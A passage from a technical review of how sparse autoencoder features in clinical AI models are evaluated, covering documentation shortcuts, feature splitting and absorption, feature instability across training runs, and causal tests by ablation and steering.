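Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the features at layer 6 as clinical concepts that the model has built from individual events. This is plausible for some features, but responding to many tokens is weak evidence for it. A feature could respond to 30 tokens because they all belong to one ward's standard set of orders. They also report that 92.2% of the features at layer 6 have more than half of their activations within one category of event, but those categories are as broad as "laboratory results" or "medications", so a feature can pass this test without tracking any one condition.

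Showing that a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained doesn't help much either, because the lookups were the most reproducible features in the model. Across three random starts, 42% of the features at the input recurred, compared with 21% at layer 6.

### Formatting in discharge notes

Free text adds shortcuts that have no medical content. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, studied two small language models that predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 1,830 of their 49,832 notes were positive.

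Their method, called CAST, has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations of one layer.
2. Show another language model the ten passages that activate each feature most, and ask it what the feature responds to. Repeat this three times.
3. Mark the feature as an artifact only if all three answers call it a matter of formatting or de-identification and unrelated to death.
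4. Subtract the contribution of every marked feature from the activations, and train the later layers of the model on what remains.

Some of the marked features respond to line breaks in lists, semicolons, tick-box answers or the transition from one section of a note to the next. Others respond to the placeholders that replace names and dates in the research database. These couldn't work in a hospital's own notes, which contain the real names and dates.

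In the best case for the smaller model, ClinicalBERT, CAST raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. In another experiment, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artifact features and features related to death. Blocking the artifact features improved the predictions, while blocking the death-related features made them worse. They conclude that CAST helps because of which features it removes, not because removing features in general makes training more robust.

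However, the gains were uneven across the eight settings in which Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary training. AUROC was significantly higher with CAST in four settings, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative for rare outcomes, was not significantly higher in any. All the runs used the same random seed and the significance tests resampled the test patients, so the results don't show how much the scores would change if the models were trained again with a different seed.

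The artifacts also may not have been shortcuts. A shortcut predicts the label in the hospital where the model learned it, so removing it should lower the score on that hospital's test notes and help only elsewhere. But CAST raised the score on notes from the same hospital. This looks more like overfitting, where the model learns accidental patterns in its training notes that do not recur even in other notes from the same hospital. Overfitting would be unsurprising with so few deaths to learn from.

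Only data from another hospital could settle this question, and the study has none. Its second test set comes from an earlier period at the same hospital, and from the database that supplied most of the notes used to train the autoencoders. Mu and Chen acknowledge that this set does not test a shift to new conditions.

The descriptions of features need checking too. Mu and Chen estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk of death. Among the features they list, the one that raises it most is described as a "soft" abdomen on examination, which is normally a reassuring finding. Another, described as the presence or absence of major surgery, has a section heading as its example text. Despite their clinical names, both features may well track how doctors fill in a note.

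### Baselines and matched patients

Simple baselines can show how much of a score requires a medical model. For coded records, the obvious baselines are token counts and record length, both of which Sainsbury and colleagues used. For images, a researcher could predict the diagnosis using only the scanner, the hospital, and the patient's age and sex.

Researchers should compare the best single feature with the best single word or code, chosen by the same search on the same patients. Token counts combine hundreds of inputs, so they are a fair baseline for a probe on all features. If the word "stent" separates cardiac notes from other notes as well as the best feature does, the feature's score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

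Two predictors can have the same AUROC and be right about different patients, so equal scores don't prove that the feature is a word detector. Scoring the feature only on notes that lack the word would help show whether it is one, as with films that lack a drain.

Another way to test a suspected artifact is to delete it from the input. Mu and Chen removed visible artifacts from the notes before training. For one version of ClinicalBERT, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.855, nearly as much as CAST did, but it lowered the AUROC in the other three settings. Deleting text can remove useful information along with the artifact, and it works only for artifacts that someone has noticed.

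Matching extends stratification to several properties at once. The researcher pairs each positive patient with a negative one of the same age and sex, from the same hospital, with a note of similar length, then computes the AUROC on the matched set. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* uses a similar method to compare demographic groups, sampling the same mix of findings and labels for each so that differences between groups can't come from their diseases.

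Matching on the wrong property can remove much of the disease from the comparison. For example, troponin rises because heart muscle is damaged, so if researchers match heart attack patients with others who have the same troponin level, a feature that correctly tracks heart attacks would look useless. The properties to match on are those that accompany the disease but aren't part of it, and identifying them takes medical knowledge.

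Both methods also require someone to have recorded the shortcut. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that dividing patients by recorded attributes misses differences in the image signal that clinical logs don't record. The alternative is to have an algorithm group patients by the network's activations and look for groups with many errors. The paper argues that this can also fail, because networks learn in training to ignore irrelevant variation, so these differences may hardly show in the activations.

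### What a feature responds to

Vaidyanathan and colleagues counted how many of a chapter's ten best features fire on the bare name of a diagnosis and on several other kinds of text. The table below gives the full results for the Qwen models, and its last column shows what to expect from features that track only a hospital department's standard wording.

| Text | Features that fired, out of ten | Expected from features for a department's template |
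|---|---|---|
| Full discharge notes from the chapter | 10 | Most fire |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0 to 2.7 | Few fire |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 | Few fire |
| Notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 | Few fire |
| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0.016 at most | None fire |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues think the feature responds to the clinical story. The low counts for adjacent chapters are evidence against note length as the explanation, since a feature that tracks length would fire for those chapters too.

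However, the same results also fit features that track documentation, as the last column shows. A note from an orthopaedic ward may contain standard instructions on how much weight the patient can put on a leg, and a note from a maternity ward has its own standard sections. Features for such passages would fire on full notes and almost nothing else. The result for bare diagnoses slightly favours this reading, because a feature for heart attacks would probably fire on the words "acute myocardial infarction", but most of the ten features for a chapter don't fire on a diagnosis from it.

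The claim that all ten features fire on full notes is also hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. If a feature fires on every note in its chapter and on 6% of other notes, its AUROC is at least 0.94. In Qwen3-8B-Base, an average of 0.6 of the ten features, or 6%, fired on adjacent notes, yet the best feature averages only 0.88 against all other chapters. According to the paper, all ten fire "by construction" because the researchers chose them for their high AUROCs, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a feature fires on every positive note. The researchers may therefore have assumed that all ten fire without counting them. Alternatively, the two results may not be comparable, since the AUROCs come from activations averaged over the whole note.

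The label may also have leaked into the search for features. In the paper's classification task, the notes keep their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, which contains the answer. If the notes used in the search kept it too, some of the best features may simply respond to that section.

A better test would keep the medical facts the same and change the format, for example by rewriting each note as plain prose without headings or standard phrases. A feature should still fire on the rewritten notes only if it tracks the disease rather than the template.

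### Transfer to other data

Data from another source can partly test whether a feature depends on local templates and habits, because these differ from place to place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built concept centers from discharge notes and applied them without refitting to patients' questions, which have no hospital template. The centers kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over chance. Qwen3.5-27B kept the most, with its AUROC falling from 0.868 on the notes to 0.815 on the questions. Qwen3-8B-Base kept the least, falling from 0.792 to 0.630.

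This is good evidence that hospital formatting explains little of the result for Qwen3.5-27B, but formatting remains a serious possible explanation for Qwen3-8B-Base. The percentages can also mislead, since II-Medical-8B kept 76% of its advantage but started at only 0.691 and ended at 0.646. The test applies to directions that combine features from the whole dictionary, so it doesn't show that the best single feature for each chapter would transfer as well. Shared vocabulary could also explain some of the success, since patients and doctors both use ordinary words like "knee".

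The ECG study tests single features more strongly by transferring them to the 21,799 German recordings of PTB-XL. Without any adjustment to the new data, the features reached similar maximum values, with a median of about 22.8 compared with 24 on the Boston recordings, so the new equipment did not affect them much.

The Boston and German labels also came from different sources. The Boston labels came from the ECG machine's automatic report, so a feature could have scored well by tracking the quirks of that software. Cardiologists supplied the German diagnoses, so this explanation is unlikely for the features that did well there. The two sets of labels match only loosely, however, because the German labels are five broad groups of diagnoses and the Boston labels were 16 specific ones. Duan and colleagues also show a feature for premature beats and one for atrial fibrillation firing on the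 expected part of the trace in individual German recordings, which is encouraging but anecdotal.

Testing on data from another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is less strongly correlated with the disease there. If the second hospital inserts drains in 40% of its pneumothorax patients instead of 80%, and still in 5% of other patients, the drain detector's AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.675. If both hospitals use drains at the same rates, it stays at 0.875. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a drain detector could pass external tests in many countries and still miss every patient who has not yet received one.

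## Whether one concept corresponds to one feature

Even a feature that responds to a disease and to no shortcut may respond to only part of the disease. Searching for the best single feature assumes that the autoencoder gives each clinical concept its own feature, but training doesn't enforce this. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, which an autoencoder can achieve while splitting a concept across several features or combining it with something else. The best feature can therefore score poorly even when the model encodes the concept, or score well while also representing other things.

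### Splitting

A concept is split when the dictionary has features for its parts but none for the whole. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that splits into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. Heart failure could split the same way, since doctors distinguish hearts that pump weakly from hearts that pump normally but fill poorly. Suppose each kind accounts for half of heart failure patients, and the dictionary has a perfect feature for each. Each feature alone would then detect 50% of the patients with no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.75, while the two together would score 1. With five equally common kinds, each perfect feature would score only 0.60.

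When a concept is split across features, the score of a k-feature probe jumps as another feature is added, as it did for uppercase and lowercase L. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more feature raises the F1 by more than 0.03, and the jumps in the cases they inspected were between 0.05 and 0.1. They found more splits in sparser autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders split concepts more often than those with a penalty on feature values.

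Splitting is a problem for a study that reports only the best feature. A larger dictionary could lower the best score for heart failure in general and raise it for one kind of heart failure, even though the medical model has not changed. Splitting need not make interpretation harder, since the narrower features are easy to recognize and may be more useful to a doctor than a single feature for the broad concept.

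### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary appears to have a feature for the whole concept. That feature activates on most cases of the concept but fails to activate on some, where a more specific feature activates instead.

The pressure towards sparsity can keep a general feature off when a more specific one is active. Acute decompensation is a sudden worsening of heart failure, so an autoencoder could represent a case by activating a "heart failure" feature and an "acute" feature. It could also build both directions into the acute feature and leave the general one off. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, each is present with strength 1, and every feature's direction has length 1. The sum of feature values is then 1 + 1 = 2 for two active features and $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ for the combined one. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so a penalty on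 that sum favours the combined feature. With TopK, using the combined feature frees a place among the $k$ active features.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with artificial activations made from four known properties. One property was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. They then made one of the rarer properties occur only together with the common one. The feature for the common property fired only when the rarer one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the common property's occurrences.

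In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes, 100 are about heart failure, and 40 of those describe an acute decompensation. The general feature fires on 57 of the other 60 heart failure notes and on none of the 40 acute ones, where an acute feature fires on 38:

| | Other heart failure notes (60) | Acute notes (40) | Notes without heart failure (900) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | 57 | 0 | 18 (2%) | 0.775 |
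| Acute feature | 0 | 38 | 9 (1%) | 0.685 |
| Either feature | 57 | 38 | 27 (3%) | 0.96 |

The AUROC of the general feature is (1 + 0.57 − 0.02)/2 = 0.775, and that of the pair is (1 + 0.95 − 0.03)/2 = 0.96. A researcher who looked only at the best feature would conclude that the model has a mediocre representation of heart failure. The overall score also doesn't show which cases the feature misses. With only the 40 acute notes as positives, the general feature scores 0.49, just below chance, so an alarm based on it would miss all the acute patients, who need treatment most urgently.

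The AUROC can't distinguish absorption from splitting, because going from one feature to two raises it in the same way in both cases. The decoder directions do differ. Each direction represents its own part of the concept after a clean split, whereas after absorption the general feature's direction still represents heart failure as a whole and the acute feature's direction includes both heart failure and acuteness.

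Absorption can also occur without the jump. If 20 features each take over two of the 40 acute notes, adding one of them raises the AUROC from 0.775 to about 0.785 and the F1 by less than 0.02, which is below the 0.03 threshold. A slow rise over many features may therefore come from absorption, even though it looks as if the model represents the concept only diffusely.

How much absorption matters depends on how activations are pooled. A note about an acute decompensation probably mentions heart failure in several ways, and the general feature may fire on some of them, in which case its maximum over tokens would still be high. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead average the activations before encoding them, so a gap in the general feature can affect the whole note.

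Vaidyanathan and colleagues say they used broad ICD chapters partly because absorption mostly affects fine-grained concepts. They describe absorption as specific concepts disappearing into broader features, but Chanin and colleagues found the opposite, that the general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. A feature for circulatory disease should therefore be more exposed to absorption than a feature for one kind of heart attack.

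### How researchers detected absorption

Chanin and colleagues identified the problem in 2024 by testing whether language models' features track the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although a dense probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

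The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the dense probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting it to zero damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

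They turned this case into a general measure:

1. Find the features for a letter with a k-feature probe, so that ordinary splits are included.
2. Collect the words that a dense probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Estimate how much the model's answer for each word depends on each active feature.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than all others and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the dense probe.

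The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the dense probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates the problem because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

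The measure would be harder to apply to diagnoses. The first letter of a word is never in doubt, but when a note is coded for heart failure and the heart failure feature doesn't fire, the code may be wrong. A researcher would have to read a sample of the missed notes, check whether they share a subtype or a phrase, and look for another feature that fires on them.

Matryoshka autoencoders, a later design, address the cause of absorption by arranging features in nested groups and training the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation without the rest. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the smallest group holds 512 of the 16,384 features, or 1/32. If "heart failure" is in that group and "acute decompensation" isn't, leaving the "heart failure" feature off makes the small group's reconstruction worse. This discourages absorption only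 when the general and the specific feature fall into different groups, and a clinical concept may be too rare in the training data to be among the first 512.

Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with versions trained on 500 million, and those trained on less data often showed less absorption.

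### Mixed features

A feature can also cover more than the label, sometimes because the data don't distinguish the concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that if two properties always occur together in the activations, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every patient on a ventilator in the training data also receives a sedative, one feature for both can reconstruct the activations as well as two.

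A single feature can also combine properties that merely tend to occur together. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a feature in their health-record model that responds most often to high troponin (30% of its activations), but also to a high white blood cell count and to electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other feature. It would probably also do well in a probe for heart attacks, but the label "heart attack" would leave out much of what it responds to.

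AUROC falls only slightly when a feature mixes two concepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are about heart attacks and a different 100 are about sepsis. A feature fires on 80% of both groups and on 2% of the remaining 800 notes. As a heart attack detector, it has a false-positive rate of 96/900, or 10.7%, and an AUROC of 0.847. A feature that fired on 80% of the heart attack notes and 2% of all other notes would have an AUROC of 0.89. But fewer than half of the notes on which the mixed feature fires are about heart attacks, and its AUROC for telling heart attacks from sepsis is 0.5.

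A researcher can check whether a feature mixes concepts by scoring it against every available label, then testing it on pairs of conditions that both score well. This finds only mixtures of concepts that have labels. Another approach is to train a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite work that did this and split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". On that evidence, a feature can be divided into smaller units of meaning, and whether it counts as one concept depends on how finely the researcher divides it.

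### The rotation argument

A one-feature score depends on the dictionary as well as on the medical model, for a reason that Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, set out for linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity rule. Let $W$ hold the feature directions and $z$ the feature values, so that $Wz$ is the reconstruction. Choose any rotation $Q$ of the coordinates and define a second dictionary by

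$$W'=WQ,\qquad z'=Q^{\top}z .$$

Because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, the reconstruction is unchanged:

$$W'z'=WQQ^{\top}z=Wz .$$

A probe on one feature may perform differently in the two dictionaries, but a probe on all the features does equally well in both. If $a$ is its vector of weights in the first dictionary, then the weights $Q^{\top}a$ give identical predictions in the second, since $(Q^{\top}a)^{\top}z'=a^{\top}z$.

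Suppose $z_1$ is 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for everyone else, and $z_2$ is 1 for a random half of all patients. The AUROC of $z_1$ is 1. A second dictionary uses the coordinates

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

This change of coordinates combines a rotation with a reflection, and the argument also holds for it. Each new coordinate has an AUROC of 0.875, although their sum recovers $z_1$ exactly. Spreading the disease signal evenly over 16 coordinates in the same way lowers the best single-coordinate AUROC to 0.64. In both cases, a probe on all the coordinates still has an AUROC of 1 because no information has been lost.

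Real sparse autoencoders have less freedom than this, because a rotated code usually needs more active features, which the sparsity rule discourages. But training for sparsity tends to produce the features that describe the training data with the fewest active at once, and these may not match a hospital's diagnosis codes. Gupte and colleagues therefore claim only that a concept *can* become spread across features while reconstruction stays good.

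The researchers also trained two language models for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation, and trained control versions on human text. After they adjusted the original autoencoder to each new model, reconstruction was nearly as good as in the controls. In Pythia-160M, probes on all features also matched the controls, but probes on the single best feature remained worse, so the information was still there but less concentrated in one feature. In Gemma-2-2B, adjusting the autoencoder mostly restored the performance of the single-feature probes. The researchers trained each sequence of models only once, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could partly be chance.

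This matters for medical models adapted from general ones. For the MedGemma models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the original Gemma models. A low score for the best feature in MedGemma could therefore come from a dictionary that fits MedGemma poorly, even if medical training had improved how well the model represented the disease.

### Whether the same features come back

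If a feature is a unit of the medical model, an autoencoder retrained from a different random start should learn it again. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if the direction of one of the new autoencoder's features has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original.

Sainsbury and colleagues use this standard for the 21% recurrence rate they report for layer 6 of their health-record model. They warn readers to treat individual features as illustrations, not stable findings. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 was for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features. They found 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder probably lacks some interpretable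 features.

Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower because their model is smaller and has a narrower vocabulary. Paulo and Belrose's results make model size an unlikely reason, since their smaller models and smaller dictionaries agreed more. A shortage of training data is another possible reason. In Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched a version trained on 500 million activations rose from 2% with 5 million training activations to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

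Their study varies the amount of data but not the random start. Two of the three matched pairs printed have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. If they did, agreement between runs with different starts could be even lower. The study also has no second run with 500 million activations, so it is unclear how high the match rate could go.

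Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run 75% of the time on average. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none.

| Work | Model | What differed between runs | Features matched |
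|---|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Health-record model | Random start | 21% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Random start | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Random start | 42% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 or 500 million activations | 29% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Random start | 75% on average |

The percentages are not fully comparable because Paulo and Belrose, like Ghosh and colleagues, require both the encoder and decoder directions to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. The percentages also depend on the type of autoencoder. With a penalty on feature values instead of TopK, fewer than 1% of the GPT-2 features were unstable, but the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately.

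The unstable features in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them barely harmed reconstruction or the model's predictions. A feature selected as the best match for a clinical concept may therefore be more stable than average. Features for rare diseases are more of a concern, because features that seldom fire are the most likely to disappear.

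Accuracy with a single feature can stay fairly steady even if the features themselves change. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.756 after training on 5 million activations, 0.797 after 50 million and 0.805 after 500 million. Each dictionary had a feature that predicted the label reasonably well, but it may not have been the same feature each time. In one loosely matched pair that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a feature seemed to respond to medical words, particularly about cancer and disease, while its nearest counterpart in the larger run responded to mathematics and code.

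### Why a direction can be stable when features are not

One clinical result seems to contradict this instability. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new dictionary of 65,536 features on II-Medical-8B, a medical language model. They had otherwise used its parent model's dictionary. They computed the concept center of each ICD chapter with both dictionaries. The cosine similarity between the two versions averaged 0.835 and ranged from 0.784 to 0.865 across the 17 chapters. They conclude that the concept centers don't depend on which dictionary is used to compute them.

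The agreement is real, since unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to zero. But it concerns directions built from the whole dictionary, and these can agree when no single feature does. Because the decoder is linear, a concept center equals the difference between two average reconstructions:

$$v_C=W_{\text{dec}}\big(\bar z_{\text{in}}-\bar z_{\text{out}}\big)=\bar{\hat x}_{\text{in}}-\bar{\hat x}_{\text{out}}\approx\bar x_{\text{in}}-\bar x_{\text{out}}$$

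Here "in" and "out" stand for notes inside and outside the chapter, and the constant that the decoder adds cancels. If the autoencoder reconstructs well, the result is close to the difference between the average original activations, which doesn't depend on the dictionary. Two good dictionaries should therefore produce similar concept centers, even if one represents circulatory disease with one feature and the other uses fifty.

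On this view, it is surprising that the similarity isn't higher. A cosine of 0.835 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees, even though the new dictionary accounts for 97.4% of the variance in the activations. This is probably because differences between chapters make up only a small part of that variance, so a small overall error can still distort them. The borrowed dictionary, trained on another model, may also fit less well. A useful control would compare each chapter's direction in one dictionary with the other chapters' directions in the second. If those similarities were also high, much of the 0.835 could reflect something the chapters share.

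Gerasimov and colleagues show that a group of features can be stable even when the individual features in it are not. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions in the plane describe the data about equally well. The plane itself was much more reproducible. The unstable features of GPT-2 also occupied a similar region of the activation space from run to run, although this doesn't prove that all of them are unstable for this reason.

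Different dictionaries might split kidney impairment into different features. One might have features for mild, moderate and severe impairment, and another for sudden and long-standing impairment. A probe for "acute kidney failure" that uses all the features would do well with either dictionary, but a probe that uses the best single feature would do well only with the second.

A study that makes a claim about one feature can test it by training several dictionaries, finding the best-scoring feature in each, and reporting those features' scores and how similar their directions are. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from features that recurred across many runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as ordinary ones did. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute for a large language model, but it should take much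 less for the health-record model of Sainsbury and colleagues, which has only 14.5 million parameters.

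## Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can correlate strongly with a disease and still have no effect on the model's output. A probe's score doesn't depend on that output, so to find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the output responds.

### Why a good predictor can be idle

Suppose a model stores evidence of heart failure in two features, A and B. Both are 1 for every patient with heart failure and 0 for everyone else, but the model computes its risk score from B alone. A one-feature probe on A has an AUROC of 1, yet setting A to zero leaves every risk score unchanged. Real dictionaries could easily contain such pairs, because splitting and absorption spread a concept over several related features. A layer may also hold information that the model uses only for another task or doesn't use at all.

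Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made this point in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of the early language model BERT. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations and measured how much its behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it. The chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues is a medical example of the same mismatch, since sex was easy to read but hardly mattered to the classifier.

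### Ablation, steering and attribution

Let $z_i$ be the value of a feature, $d_i$ its direction and $x$ the activation. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering adds a push along its direction:

$$x_{\text{ablated}}=x-z_i d_i,\qquad x_{\text{steered}}=x+\varepsilon d_i$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the push. In mean ablation, the researcher sets the feature to its average value over many inputs instead of zero. In each case, the researcher runs the rest of the model on the changed activation and compares the output with the original.

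Gradient attribution predicts the result without running the changed model. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes with each entry of the activation. If $\Delta(x)$ is the change that an intervention makes to the activation, the predicted effect, averaged over inputs, is

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^{\top}\nabla F(x)\big]$$

If a feature has a value of 4 and the output rises by 0.1 per unit along the feature's direction, ablating the feature should lower the output by about 0.4. That rate comes from the gradient, which one backward pass through the model gives for a whole record, so a researcher can screen 8,192 features without running 8,192 ablations. But the prediction is exact only for very small changes, so the researcher still has to check the important features by ablating or steering them.

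Sainsbury and colleagues ablate a feature in their health-record model by subtracting only its contribution from the original activation, as in the formula above. The more obvious method, setting the feature to zero and replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, also adds the reconstruction error. In their model, this error is about 10% at every position and can mask the effect of one feature. Subtracting only the feature's contribution cut the noise in their experiment by a factor of 86, from ±0.43 to ±0.005 in units of the odds ratio.

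### Why observed activations do not settle the question

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on how features and outputs vary together generally can't replace these experiments, however much of it a researcher collects.

In the heart failure example, the model's risk score could equal A, B or their average, and every patient would get the same score in all three cases. Correlations, AUROCs and probe weights would therefore be identical too. But setting A to zero in a patient with heart failure would lower the score by 1, 0 or 0.5, respectively. Ablation can distinguish the three models because it makes A and B differ, which they never do in the patient data.

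The proof by Guo and colleagues extends this to any direction in which the observed activations don't vary. Adding a term to the output that responds only to that direction leaves the observations unchanged, but it can give an intervention along that direction any effect. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the activations within a group could differ in at most ten independent directions. Steering moved the activations almost entirely outside those directions.

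Clinical datasets are larger but have the same problem. An ECG recording produces 921,600 numbers at each layer of the model Duan and colleagues studied, so 15,000 recordings can cover fewer than 2% of the possible directions. The problem mostly disappears if the output depends only on an average over all positions, which has 768 entries. Access to the model also solves it, because the gradient shows how the output responds in directions the data don't cover.

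### Three reasons a probe gets the effect wrong

A probe can still produce a prediction about the effect of an intervention. If a linear regression of the output on a feature has a slope of 0.5, it predicts that lowering the feature by 2 lowers the output by 1. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution $\alpha$ is exactly the sum of three terms, each corresponding to a different kind of mistake.

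One comes from curvature. Suppose a risk score jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature passes 5 and is flat elsewhere, and that half of the patients have a value of 0 and half a value of 10. The regression gives a slope of 0.1, but a small push changes nobody's score. (In this example the gradient is misleading too. It is zero for every patient, although full ablation would lower the score of half of them by 1, as the regression predicts.)

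Another mistake arises when two features, A and B, vary together. A regression on A attributes B's effect to A, but an intervention on A leaves B unchanged. The same mistake occurs if the probe reads only the last token of a text while the ablation also changes earlier tokens.

The remaining mistake, multiplying a feature's average value by the average slope, affects only interventions whose size varies between notes, such as ablation. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 in one note out of ten and zero in the others, and the output rises by 0.5 per unit of the feature in the notes where it is active but doesn't respond to it in the rest. Ablation lowers the output by 5 in a tenth of the notes, or 0.5 on average. Multiplying the average value of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 gives a fall of only 0.05. Features for rare diseases are especially prone to this error. Steering avoids it because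 it changes the feature by the same amount in every note.

### How large the error is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured these errors in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the models or tasks was medical. The tasks included naming capitals and languages, completing patterns, and doing simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the right answer.

For small steering steps, the attribution matched the real effect almost exactly, while the probe's slope was too large by a median factor of 130 to 400, depending on the model. When ablating a single feature changed the output at all, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

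Random guessing would get half of the directions right. The probe's score is low partly because the comparison counts a prediction of no change as wrong. For about a third of the selected features in three of the four models, the gradient predicted a real effect and the probe predicted practically none. The probe read only the last token, where almost all of these features never fired. Averaging over tokens removed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects overall. The gap between gradients and probes is therefore real, though a better-designed probe would probably do better on direction.

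For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method for finding important features ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature changed the activation four times as much as ablating the other, but hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers selected this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often a feature's rank fails to match its effect on the output.

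In a more systematic test, they chose sets of up to ten features using some prompts and then ablated each set on other prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than those chosen by the statistical method from the Turkish example in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

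A clinical probe is less directly tied to the model's behaviour than the probes in this study, because it predicts a label assigned by a medical coder or cardiologist rather than the model's own output. A feature could therefore predict the label perfectly even if the model always gave the wrong diagnosis.

### Steering language models towards a diagnosis

In the most extensive clinical test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave each of their eleven language models a discharge summary and asked which of 17 ICD chapters, each labeled with a letter, the main diagnosis belonged to. They added the concept center for the correct chapter, scaled to a fixed length, at the last token of the prompt and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They tried every layer and strengths from 1 to 100 in both directions, chose the best combination on half the notes, and reported its effect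 on the other half.

Four controls test whether the diagnosis itself causes the effect:

- **Shuffled labels.** They add a direction built from notes with shuffled chapter labels. If it works as well, the effect comes from the procedure and not from the diagnosis.
- **Wrong chapter.** They add the direction for a different chapter. If this also helps, any push towards medical content would do.
- **Random directions.** They add random vectors of the same length at the same layer, which shows what an arbitrary disturbance does.
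- **Output direction.** They add the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter. If the concept center were a disguised version of it, the two would point the same way and have the same effect.

The table gives the results. The last column subtracts the average effect of the random directions.

| Model | Probability before steering | Change | Change beyond random directions |
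|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
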